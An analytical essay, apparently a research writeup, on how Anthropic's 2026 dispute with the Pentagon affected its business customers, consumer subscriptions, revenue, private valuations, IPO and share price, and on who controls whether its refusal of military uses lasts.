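Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public sector sales, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (income expected to repeat each year) from the Pentagon, according to The Standard. His figure included contracts that Anthropic expected but had not yet won. He had forecast more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026, and said most of it might disappear if defence contractors left too. By January, public sector sales were running at four times their December rate, and he had projected several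 billion dollars within five years. Nobody can verify much of the loss he estimated, because it was future growth.

Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said the government's actions had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million. He said one customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, saying that the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more. The partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work had been expected to bring in more than $100 million of future sales. The executives also said that a customer had called off a sales meeting and that two financial firms would not sign deals worth $80 million until they could cancel at will. The $80 million may be part of the $180 million.

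It is unclear how many of these deals Anthropic lost for good. When Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, she wrote that three deals worth over $180 million had fallen apart on the verge of closing. Those deals could have been revived once the injunction removed the reason for the delay. In its August account of the harm, the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not list the stalled deals. It described the billions in losses as what Anthropic feared if the full measures took effect, and noted that the injunction had limited the immediate damage.

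The government did not dispute that contractors were reconsidering Claude. This makes the executives' general account more credible, but the government's lawyers had little way of knowing why a private company had delayed a contract, and they were mainly contesting other points. The executives also chose which customers to describe, and they had no reason to tell the court about any who signed larger contracts that week.

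### Why customers with no defence work might hesitate

A bank that sold nothing to the Pentagon had no legal duty to drop Claude under either supply chain designation. It could still have had good reasons to wait before building Claude into its business, because replacing an AI model later costs much more than choosing a different one at the start.

Suppose the bank thinks Claude would save it $200,000 a year more than a rival's model, but also sees a 5% chance that a new government measure will force it to replace Claude in a hurry, at a cost of $5 million. The expected cost of that risk is $250,000, so the bank should choose the rival even though it is 95% sure nothing will happen. If the two models are equally good, a much smaller risk would be enough to make the rival the better choice.

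At an early hearing, Anthropic's lawyer asked the government to promise that it would take no further retaliatory action before the next one. James Harlow of the Justice Department replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Customers negotiating contracts that week therefore could not know whether the government would go beyond the measures it had already announced.

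Financial firms appear often in Smith's account, possibly because they answer to federal regulators. By the first week of March, the Treasury had stopped using Claude, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had been told to block access to it. Bank managers might have wondered how an examiner would view a supplier that the government had just called a national security risk. Their prominence in the account could also reflect how much banks spend on software.

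Some customers worried about being publicly associated with Anthropic. Lin found that many large businesses had indicated it was not worth the trouble to publicly choose Anthropic over a competitor. Others may have doubted that the company could keep up with its rivals if it lost billions of dollars in sales. That doubt can be partly self-fulfilling, since a developer with fewer committed customers finds it harder to pay for the computers it needs.

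Asking for a right to cancel at will was a sensible compromise. The customer would not have to pay for a model it could no longer use, though it would still bear the cost of rebuilding its systems. The clause moves the risk of paying for an unusable model to Anthropic, which cannot easily pass it on. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put the company's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and reported that it could not cancel most of them. A customer that signs with such a clause is therefore worth less to Anthropic than one committed for three years.

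### Who stayed and who left

Anthropic's most important distributors kept offering Claude. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could continue to do so for customers other than the Pentagon, and Google and Amazon kept Claude available for work outside defence. Many businesses reach Claude through these companies' cloud services, so withdrawing it would have cut off customers who had no part in the dispute.

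All three had a financial interest in reading the designation narrowly, because they earned money from Anthropic as well as from the government. But they also had a lot to lose if they misread the law, so their reading carried some weight with smaller companies that could not afford a team of procurement lawyers.

The cloud companies' dealings with Anthropic grew after the injunction. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It later agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, although SpaceXAI's model, Grok, had been competing to replace Claude at the Pentagon. Hegseth's boycott would have forbidden both agreements, but a court had suspended it before either was signed, so the agreements do not show what the suppliers would have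 done had it stayed in force.

Defence contractors were quicker to leave. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and expected little effect, because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. That was bad for Anthropic, since a contractor that can easily replace Claude has little reason to defend the company. It is undisputed that many defence contractors were looking to end their reliance on Claude before the injunction, but there is no public count of how many did. In the March findings, Lin mentioned only three government contractors that had ended their contracts or been told by agencies to do so.

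Meanwhile, the number of customers spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year doubled, from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That period includes all 27 days in which the broadest measures were in force. More than 100 worried business customers was a lot for a company with 500 accounts of that size, although some of the worried customers may have had smaller accounts. Even so, Anthropic gained large customers faster than it could have lost them.

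### What business buyers seem to care about

No published survey appears to ask business buyers whether a supplier's safety commitments, or its disputes with a government, affect what they buy. Such a survey would be useful but hard to interpret, because a manager who says safety matters may still choose the cheapest model that works.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to figures from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software. Ramp's clients are not a random sample of businesses, and may include relatively few big defence contractors. But the figures make it unlikely that ordinary companies abandoned Claude in large numbers. The complaints Axios reported that June were about the cost of AI, and some companies were looking at free open-source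 models instead.

Programmers also seem willing to accept some political risk to use a model they like. On OpenRouter, a service that lets them switch between many companies' models, the most used model in February came from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A Chinese supplier carries more political risk for an American user than Anthropic did. But OpenRouter users can change models in minutes, so they have much less reason than a bank to worry about losing a supplier.

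There is little evidence of how buyers outside the United States responded. The Pentagon's measures largely did not apply to a German manufacturer with no American military business, for example. Such a company might have welcomed a supplier that had resisted pressure to allow mass surveillance, though Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans. Foreign buyers had a better reason to worry in June, when the US export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide three days after its launch. Any American developer carries this risk, so it may push foreign buyers towards suppliers in other countries more than towards OpenAI or Google. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June about Anthropic's position.

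### Claude's rise to first place

Consumers reacted within hours. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app ranking on Saturday 28 February, the day after Hegseth broke with Anthropic. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and a campaign to cancel ChatGPT was spreading online. One Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete the app received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios.

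*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. On 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

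These changes look large partly because Claude started small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, and OpenAI had recently reported 900 million weekly users. App rankings reflect recent downloads rather than total users, so a much smaller app could reach first place. ChatGPT had returned to first place by 9 March, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

Comparing one day with the next also exaggerates the damage to ChatGPT. Lee reports that its daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday, but many people use it for work or school and would not have opened it that day anyway. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2%. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

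Factors besides the Pentagon dispute also helped Claude. It had ranked 124th in late January and first entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign that attacked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot, which made switching easier. Some people leaving ChatGPT objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a pro-Trump political group.

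Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from another market research firm, attributes Claude's success largely to better products and advertising, and notes that the app had been climbing since January. This probably underrates the dispute's effect. Lee's figures show Claude rising more than 20 places between 22 and 28 February, so it must have been outside the top 20 a week before it reached first place. If Lee and 9to5Mac are using the same ranking, the effect of the Super Bowl had largely faded by then. The last jump coincided with the dispute, and it is hard to see what else could have caused most of it.

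### Whether the new users stayed and paid

Some of the new users paid immediately. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day, a total of about 60%. These figures do not show how many subscribers renewed a month later.

Better evidence comes from Indagari, a firm that analyses card payments by about 28 million American consumers. Its data show the steepest rise in new subscribers from late January through February, mostly on the $20 monthly plan, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. A record number of former users also returned in February, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. Much of this growth came before the final break with the Pentagon, although the dispute was already in the news by mid-February.

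Claude had about 75% more paying consumers by mid-May than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The gains continued after a spike in sign-ups in March, so either some of the people who joined because of the dispute stayed or others replaced them. Anthropic said in March that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. The two figures may differ because Indagari's data, the basis for the 75% figure, covers only some American cardholders, or because some of the March subscribers cancelled.

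The Next Web also suggests that the June export controls helped Claude with consumers, as the Pentagon dispute had in March. Indagari's data ended in mid-May, so they cannot support that claim.

Surveys of the general public show a more modest increase. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults three times which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April. The increase was only just statistically significant, and would not have been if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services at once. The surveys covered about 5,000 people in total, but only 50 to 90 in each round had used Claude. They also began after Claude had reached first place, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Still, the share barely changed between mid-March and April, whereas it would have fallen if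 most of the new users had lost interest within a month.

Claude was also keeping more of its users before the dispute, which means people were already finding it more useful. Its churn, the share of users who stop using an app over a given period, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, according to Apptopia, while ChatGPT's was 25%. Almost all of Claude's improvement came before 28 February, so the drop doesn't show whether people who joined in protest stayed.

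The consumer response was worth much less than the business Anthropic feared losing. A million extra subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, so replacing $2 billion in lost business sales would take more than eight million extra subscribers for a full year. Outside estimates of Anthropic's whole consumer audience, including people who paid nothing, ranged from 18 to 30 million. Futurum Group estimated that about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses. Popularity with consumers may have helped Anthropic in other ways, such as by making Claude familiar to people who choose software at work, but no figure measures this.

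### Revenue after the dispute

Anthropic's revenue grew sharply throughout 2026. For most of the year the company published only an annualised rate, or run rate, which scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. A company that earns $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it has never earned that much in a year.

The difference caused some confusion in March, when Rao told the court that Anthropic's revenue to date had exceeded $5 billion, a month after the company announced a run rate of $14 billion. According to a Reuters article quoted by the forum user latinodev, Rao's figure covered revenue recorded from 2023 to the end of 2025, so both could be true. The choice of figure also affects how serious his forecast looks, since a loss of $2 billion would be over 40% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but only about 4% of its run rate in May.

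The run rates in the table come from latinodev's post and from Anthropic's announcements, which users quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. The growth rates are calculated from these run rates.

| Date | Run rate | Average daily growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | About $9 billion | – |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.0% |
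| End of February | $19 billion | 1.9% |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion | 1.2% |
| Early May | $47 billion | About 1.5% |

Growth was slower between the end of February and 6 April, when the government's measures were frightening customers, than just before or just after. We would expect this if some businesses had delayed signing contracts. But the figures are rounded, Anthropic chose when to publish them, and "over $30 billion" could mean well over that amount. Growth was even slower in January, before the dispute was public.

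The quarterly figures are more reliable. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth therefore fell from about 144% to 47%.

Large customers accounted for much of the increase. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which usually means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, after accounting for those who had left or cut back. Retention can be this high even if many customers leave,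 because increased spending by the others can outweigh the loss.

### Why growth does not show that the refusal was harmless

These figures do not show whether the dispute harmed or helped Anthropic. Revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the Pentagon called the company a security risk, but demand was already growing very quickly before the dispute, driven largely by programming tools such as Claude Code. That demand probably continued despite the dispute. The tools use many tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and token use brought in most of Anthropic's revenue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

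The deals that the executives described are also too small to show up in the totals. If none of them overlap and Anthropic lost them all, they come to about $380 million, or about 1.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even a much larger loss could go unnoticed. If the dispute cost Anthropic $1 billion in the second quarter, growth without the dispute would have been about 166% rather than 144%, and nobody outside the company had predicted growth closely enough to tell the difference.

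A shortage of computing power makes revenue an even worse guide. Anthropic said in its share filing that customer demand consistently exceeded its computing power, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). When a company is selling everything it can produce, a customer who leaves frees up capacity for another who is waiting, and revenue hardly changes. The loss would show in revenue only once capacity caught up with demand. Likewise, any new business the refusal attracted might have displaced other sales instead of adding to them.

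There is no good comparison company either. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business, and its revenue grew about 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. These figures do not show that refusing brings in more revenue than accepting, or how Anthropic would have done without the dispute, because OpenAI depends much more on consumers and was more than three years into the success of ChatGPT. The dispute also affected OpenAI directly, by bringing it both a contract and a boycott.

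The slowdown in the third quarter is equally poor evidence that the refusal did harm. Part of the slowdown came from growing from a larger base. Revenue had already more than doubled, so if Anthropic had added as many dollars in the third quarter as in the second, growth would still have fallen to about 59%. Anthropic also told investors that lower prices and contract discounts had cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. Without those reductions, growth would have been about 52%.

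Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described widespread reports in April that Claude's performance had declined. Thezvi adds that people disliked several of the models Anthropic released later, and that the data retention terms of Fable, its most capable model, put off some customers. The June export controls may also have reduced sales.

The Pentagon's actions do not easily explain when Anthropic's growth slowed. The legal threat to its wider business was greatest in March, but growth slowed most in the summer, when an injunction was protecting it. The effect could have been delayed, since a large contract that a bank declined in March might not have produced much revenue until August. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus still listed lost revenue among the possible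 results of the government's actions.

### Data that could separate the effects

Anthropic probably has most of the data needed to answer the question. It could compare spending on Claude by similar customers with and without federal contracts, before and after 27 February. If the two groups' spending had been growing at the same rate before that date, but then doubled among contractors and rose by 150% among the others between February and June, the gap would be a reasonable estimate of how much the government's measures reduced contractors' spending. This estimate would miss any losses from companies that hesitated despite having no federal work, so foreign customers would make a useful third group.

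The injunction of 26 March provides another way to test whether fear of the measures affected contractors' spending. If spending slowed after 27 February and recovered in April, fear would be the most likely cause. If it did not recover, contractors may have found that they liked the alternatives just as well, and a court victory would help Anthropic less than it hoped.

These comparisons would measure the effect of the penalties better than that of the refusal itself. To find out whether Anthropic's position attracted customers, someone would have to ask new buyers why they chose the company, preferably soon after they signed and without its sales staff present. Records of failed sales would help show whether the position drove customers away, especially if they included whether the customer had raised the Pentagon before or after discussing the price. The share of new contracts that customers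 can cancel at will would show how much of the risk Anthropic had taken on to keep its sales growing.

The most useful consumer figure would be the share of people who first paid for Claude between 28 February and 9 March who were still paying in the summer, compared with the same share for people who first paid in January. Indagari could probably calculate this already, because its card records cover the same people from month to month.

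## How investors valued the dispute

Investors have to account for possible future losses, which a company's past sales don't show. If they had expected the refusal to destroy much of Anthropic's business, they should have paid less for the company even before many customers had left. Instead, its value rose from $380 billion two weeks before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth broke with it to about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public nine months later. Investors might have paid even more without the dispute.

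### From $380 billion to $965 billion

Anthropic had no daily share price until November 2026. As a private company, it agreed a valuation with investors each time it raised money. In December 2025 its latest valuation was around $183 billion, and it was discussing a round that could value it at over $300 billion, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie voraus?* (2025). On 12 February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

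In early March, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* warned that the dispute endangered the more than $60 billion that over 200 investors had put into the company, half of it in February. Taken literally, Hegseth's boycott would have cut off the chips Anthropic needs to survive, because Nvidia, which sells them, also supplies the military. The $60 billion was the total invested, not an estimate of likely losses, and Axios noted that the formal designation might be much narrower than Hegseth's post.

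Others were calmer. *Mantic Monday*, a blog column about prediction markets, where people bet on future events, asked that month why markets had reacted so little to the designation. Forecasters gave it only a 28% chance of surviving in court. One reason for the low odds was that Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for six months, which made it harder to argue that Claude was dangerous.

A rough calculation shows why investors might have agreed. Suppose a designation that survived would cost Anthropic $500 million of sales a year, which is within finance chief Krishna Rao's range for Pentagon work. In February investors were paying about $27 for each dollar of annualised revenue, so those sales were worth about $13.5 billion. A 28% chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $3.8 billion, or 1% of the company's value. The boycott was a bigger worry even if it was less likely to last.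 If a lasting boycott would have halved the company's value, a 10% chance of one was an expected loss of 5%, and losing the chips could have put the company out of business.

In May investors put in another $65 billion, bringing the valuation to $965 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* gives $900 billion for the same round, probably because it leaves out the new money. The lower figure is better for judging how earlier investors had done, and by that measure the company had more than doubled in value in three months.

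The February round came before the break and the May round came after a court had suspended the broadest measures, so neither shows what investors thought during the most dangerous weeks. Investors could have panicked in March and recovered their confidence in April without affecting either valuation. They also had reason to pay more in May because Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled. Dividing each valuation by annualised revenue at the time allows a fairer comparison.

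| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion (end of October) | 19 |

Investors paid less per dollar of revenue each time. Fear of the government could explain this, but so could the ordinary expectation that a company grows more slowly as it gets larger.

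### The share offering

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, a month after the appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations. Around that time, some current and potential investors cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Reuters reporting summarised in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. The same report describes growing concern about whether huge investments in AI would pay off. That concern is a more likely explanation for the cut than the dispute, since no court ruled on the dispute that week.

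Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then settled on $83 on 18 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Investors had asked for several times the number of shares on offer. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group of technology companies at the same price, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports.

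Published valuations differ because they use different share counts and prices. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including stock options and shares promised to staff, or $1.1 trillion without them. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives a figure of $2 trillion, which includes those options and shares and uses the next day's opening price of $111.50. The $1.5 trillion figure is the best to compare with earlier funding rounds, since private valuations usually count all shares.

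These investors bought while the Pentagon still officially considered Anthropic a security risk, which the company had told them in writing. The dispute did not cut Anthropic off from capital. Rao's prediction that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive is much harder to test. If the dispute lowered the offer price by 5%, Anthropic received about $4 billion less for the shares it sold, around 20 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Outsiders would still have seen only a successful offering priced above its range.

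### What Anthropic told investors about the risk

Risk factors fill 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The length is weak evidence of danger, because a company has little to lose by including remote risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

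Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. This is plausible because a bank that chose another supplier in March might not return after a favourable ruling in August. Mint contrasts the warning with one from SpaceX, which told its own investors that it could lose government business if its relations with agencies worsened. Anthropic warned that officials' opinion of it could also affect its private customers and partners.

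The S-1's warning that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection closely matches what Anthropic's executives told the California court in March. Some customers had already done both. The S-1 therefore adds little evidence of these delays and demands, and it gives no figures for how often they occurred.

Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions. A company can be sued for misleading investors if it describes a harm as merely possible when it knows the harm has already occurred. Anthropic's lawyers therefore probably did not think it had already suffered a material loss, meaning one large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. But the company had $33 billion of revenue in nine months, so it could have lost several hundred million dollars without its lawyers considering the loss material.

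*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also listed unequal treatment among its risk factors. The company told investors that its public positions on AI could lead to investigations, enforcement that similar rivals would not face, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. It did not name President Trump.

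Anthropic stated as fact that its positions had attracted criticism from influential politicians, which anyone can check. Its fear of selective enforcement is a forecast, and not all of the government actions it listed support it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, for example, covers the whole industry. The Pentagon's designation is stronger evidence because the department applied it to Anthropic and not to other AI developers.

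Anthropic also told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly about AI policy, and expected to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's summary that the company "has no plans of changing its behavior". This statement is more informative than the warnings, because it could put off some buyers and does not protect Anthropic from the political backlash the filing describes. But it concerns political advocacy, not Anthropic's two restrictions on military use. Anthropic did not promise shareholders that it would keep those restrictions, and it could drop them while continuing to campaign for AI regulation.

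### Whether the Pentagon moved the share price

Once a company's shares trade publicly, researchers can try to measure the effect of a single piece of news. The usual method is an event study, which takes a share's return on the day of the news and subtracts the return expected from the movement of the market:

*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading, often over several months. They then compare the abnormal return with the share's normal daily swings, since an unexplained fall of 2% means little for a share that often moves 4%. They can attribute the result to the news only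 if the news was a surprise and nothing else important happened to the company at the same time.

On 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading, Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk. Its shares closed 9.1% lower, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*, though Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Worst Week Since 2020, S&P 500 In Correction Territory* gives 8.5%. "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC," said Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, according to Freedom Bunker.

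An event study cannot establish whether Michael made any difference. The table shows the 9.1% fall minus the expected return under several assumptions, with alpha set to zero.

| Assumption about what was normal | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with the S&P 500, beta of 1 | −3.7% | −5.4% |
| Moves with the Nasdaq Composite, beta of 1 | −5.3% | −3.8% |
| Moves with the Nasdaq Composite, beta of 1.5 | −7.9% | −1.2% |
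| Moves with the Nasdaq Composite, beta of 2 | −10.6% | +1.5% |
| Moves exactly like Nvidia's shares | −13.8% | +4.7% |

Anthropic's beta was unknown because its shares had traded for only one day. A beta well above 1 is plausible for an AI company on a day when investors were selling AI shares. Two large funds that hold chip stocks fell close to 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12.1%. So Anthropic's shares may have done worse than investors should have expected, or slightly better.

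The first day's trading makes the fall even harder to interpret. The shares opened at $111.50, reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17, so they were already falling before Michael spoke. At that price, investors who had bought at $83 could still sell at a 17% profit. Tejal Patel of the SOC Investment Group told Reuters that a decline is normal after a high-profile listing (The Business Times, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*). Bloomberg also reported on 20 November that Apple was developing an AI agent that might compete with Anthropic's.

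Most of the fall probably came before the interview. UA.News' *Anthropic shares fall 6% before trading* reported that the shares were already down 6.38% in early trading by 4:02 a.m. in New York, when Michael was almost certainly not yet on air. CNBC linked the drop to the wider sell-off in AI shares. Michael also had little news to give, because the appeals court had upheld the designation eight weeks earlier and Anthropic had described it in the S-1. At most, investors learned that the Pentagon was still willing to criticise the company in public after it had listed.

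Minute-by-minute prices would be more useful than the daily figures. If Anthropic's price fell sharply in the minutes after Michael spoke while other AI companies' prices did not, his remarks would be the likely cause.

The appeals court's decision on whether to rehear the case may eventually provide a better test, because investors do not know the outcome in advance. Suppose they give a rehearing a 30% chance, the court grants one, and the abnormal return that day is 1%. The probability of a rehearing has risen by 70 percentage points, so investors think a rehearing is worth about 1.4% of the company's value (1% divided by 0.7). This calculation would still need an estimate of the odds before the decision and a day without other major news about Anthropic.

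### The share price since

The shares first fell below $83 on 24 November and reached a low of $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, gives a closing price of $126.00 on 4 December, which was 52% above the offer price and about 70% above the low.

The designation was in force throughout, so it does not explain both the fall and the recovery. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) links the rebound to Nvidia reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive, after his brief removal had hurt AI shares generally. On 4 December, after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, Anthropic's shares reached a record while most other AI shares fell.

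The largest daily rise that week, 15.9%, came on 30 November, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons. *Anthropic Aktie* suggests that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. But the index company MSCI had added the shares to its global indexes, which forces some funds to buy them, and an analyst had predicted strong sales growth. The investment bank Baird set a price target of $125 the same day, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Timing alone does not justify blaming Michael for the fall on 20 November or crediting the safety delay with the larger rise ten days later.

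### How investors usually react to political stands

Research on other companies gives some idea of how investors might react. *Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren and colleagues, 2020) used event studies to examine 293 occasions when companies publicly took one side of a divisive political issue, covering 149 companies in 39 industries. On average, investors reacted negatively. Bhagwat and colleagues argue that investors see such activism as a sign that managers are diverting resources from profit towards something risky. The reaction depended on how far a stand departed from the political values of important groups such as customers and employees, and on how the company put it into practice.

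Anthropic's refusal only partly fits this description. It became a partisan issue and committed the company to more than a statement. But it began as a disagreement with a customer over the use of Anthropic's own product, after the Pentagon asked for new terms. Anthropic's staff and many consumers were also sympathetic, which by the study's reasoning should have softened investors' reaction.

The study is least helpful on the government's response. Companies that take a political stand rarely risk a government order for other businesses to boycott them, so an average from such cases is a poor guide to a small chance of a huge loss. Event studies also measure what investors expect in the first few days, and investors may be wrong.

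The findings still give reason to suspect that the refusal slightly lowered Anthropic's value. Even a 1% reduction in February would have cost shareholders $3.8 billion. But a loss that size would have been impossible to see by May, when the company was worth $520 billion more, excluding the new investment.

### Who could force a change of policy

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they can block public shareholders on ordinary matters. The seven founders hold their special share through a jointly owned company, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Thezvi notes that their voting percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues.

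The trust that elects most of the directors may not be a stronger safeguard, even though its members have no financial stake. As thezvi reads the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if employees with special voting shares support them. thezvi also thinks the trust is designed to ensure good management rather than AI safety. If so, the trustees might not resist a decision by the founders to give way. Their influence will grow once enough founders have left, so in the long run the refusal may depend on people who do not yet work at Anthropic.

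Public benefit status gives the directors a legal reason to turn down profitable work, but it does not require them to refuse the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." A future board could argue that arming a democracy serves that purpose, and Amodei has said that autonomous weapons may become important for national defence.

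Large investors that also supply Anthropic have more power over it than their voting rights give them. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa. Anthropic depends on chips from Nvidia, which committed up to $10 billion in November 2025 and later agreed to buy $10 billion of shares at the offer price. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom also joined the private sale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also sell to the Pentagon, so officials could ask them to pressure Anthropic.

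These companies would have to weigh the Pentagon's business against Anthropic's. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, if spread evenly, is about $11 billion a year, more than the $9 billion ceiling on the entire Pentagon cloud contract that Amazon shares with three other suppliers. Amazon also sells the government other things, but it clearly would not want to lose Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic's suppliers would also lose money on their shares in it if they damaged the company.

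#### The case that this control makes the refusal durable

In February Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The founders' control makes that promise more credible than it would be if shareholders could replace the board. However, Google's founders also had voting control when their company abandoned its pledge on weapons, so control allows a refusal to last but doesn't ensure that the people in charge will want it to.

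Anthropic's cash gives its founders more freedom in the short term, because the company does not urgently need to please investors who would prefer it to have the Pentagon as a customer. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and raised over $100 billion more in November.

That freedom may not last. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $450 billion on computing by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and much of that will have to come from revenue or new fundraising. Investors who cannot vote down a policy can still sell their shares, and if that lowered the share price, Anthropic would have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that public shareholders will press hardest if a competitor releases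 a better model and Anthropic appears too cautious. They have less reason to press over the Pentagon, which was never a large part of Anthropic's sales.

#### The case that it shifts the cost to shareholders

Anthropic's founders decide whether to refuse but bear only a small part of the cost. At $78 a share, each of the seven was due to keep a stake worth more than $18 billion. Together, their stakes were worth at least $126 billion, about 9% of the company's value. If the refusal reduces that value by $10 billion, the founders lose about $900 million and the other shareholders lose about $9.1 billion. The other shareholders have no way to end the refusal, even if they disagree with it.

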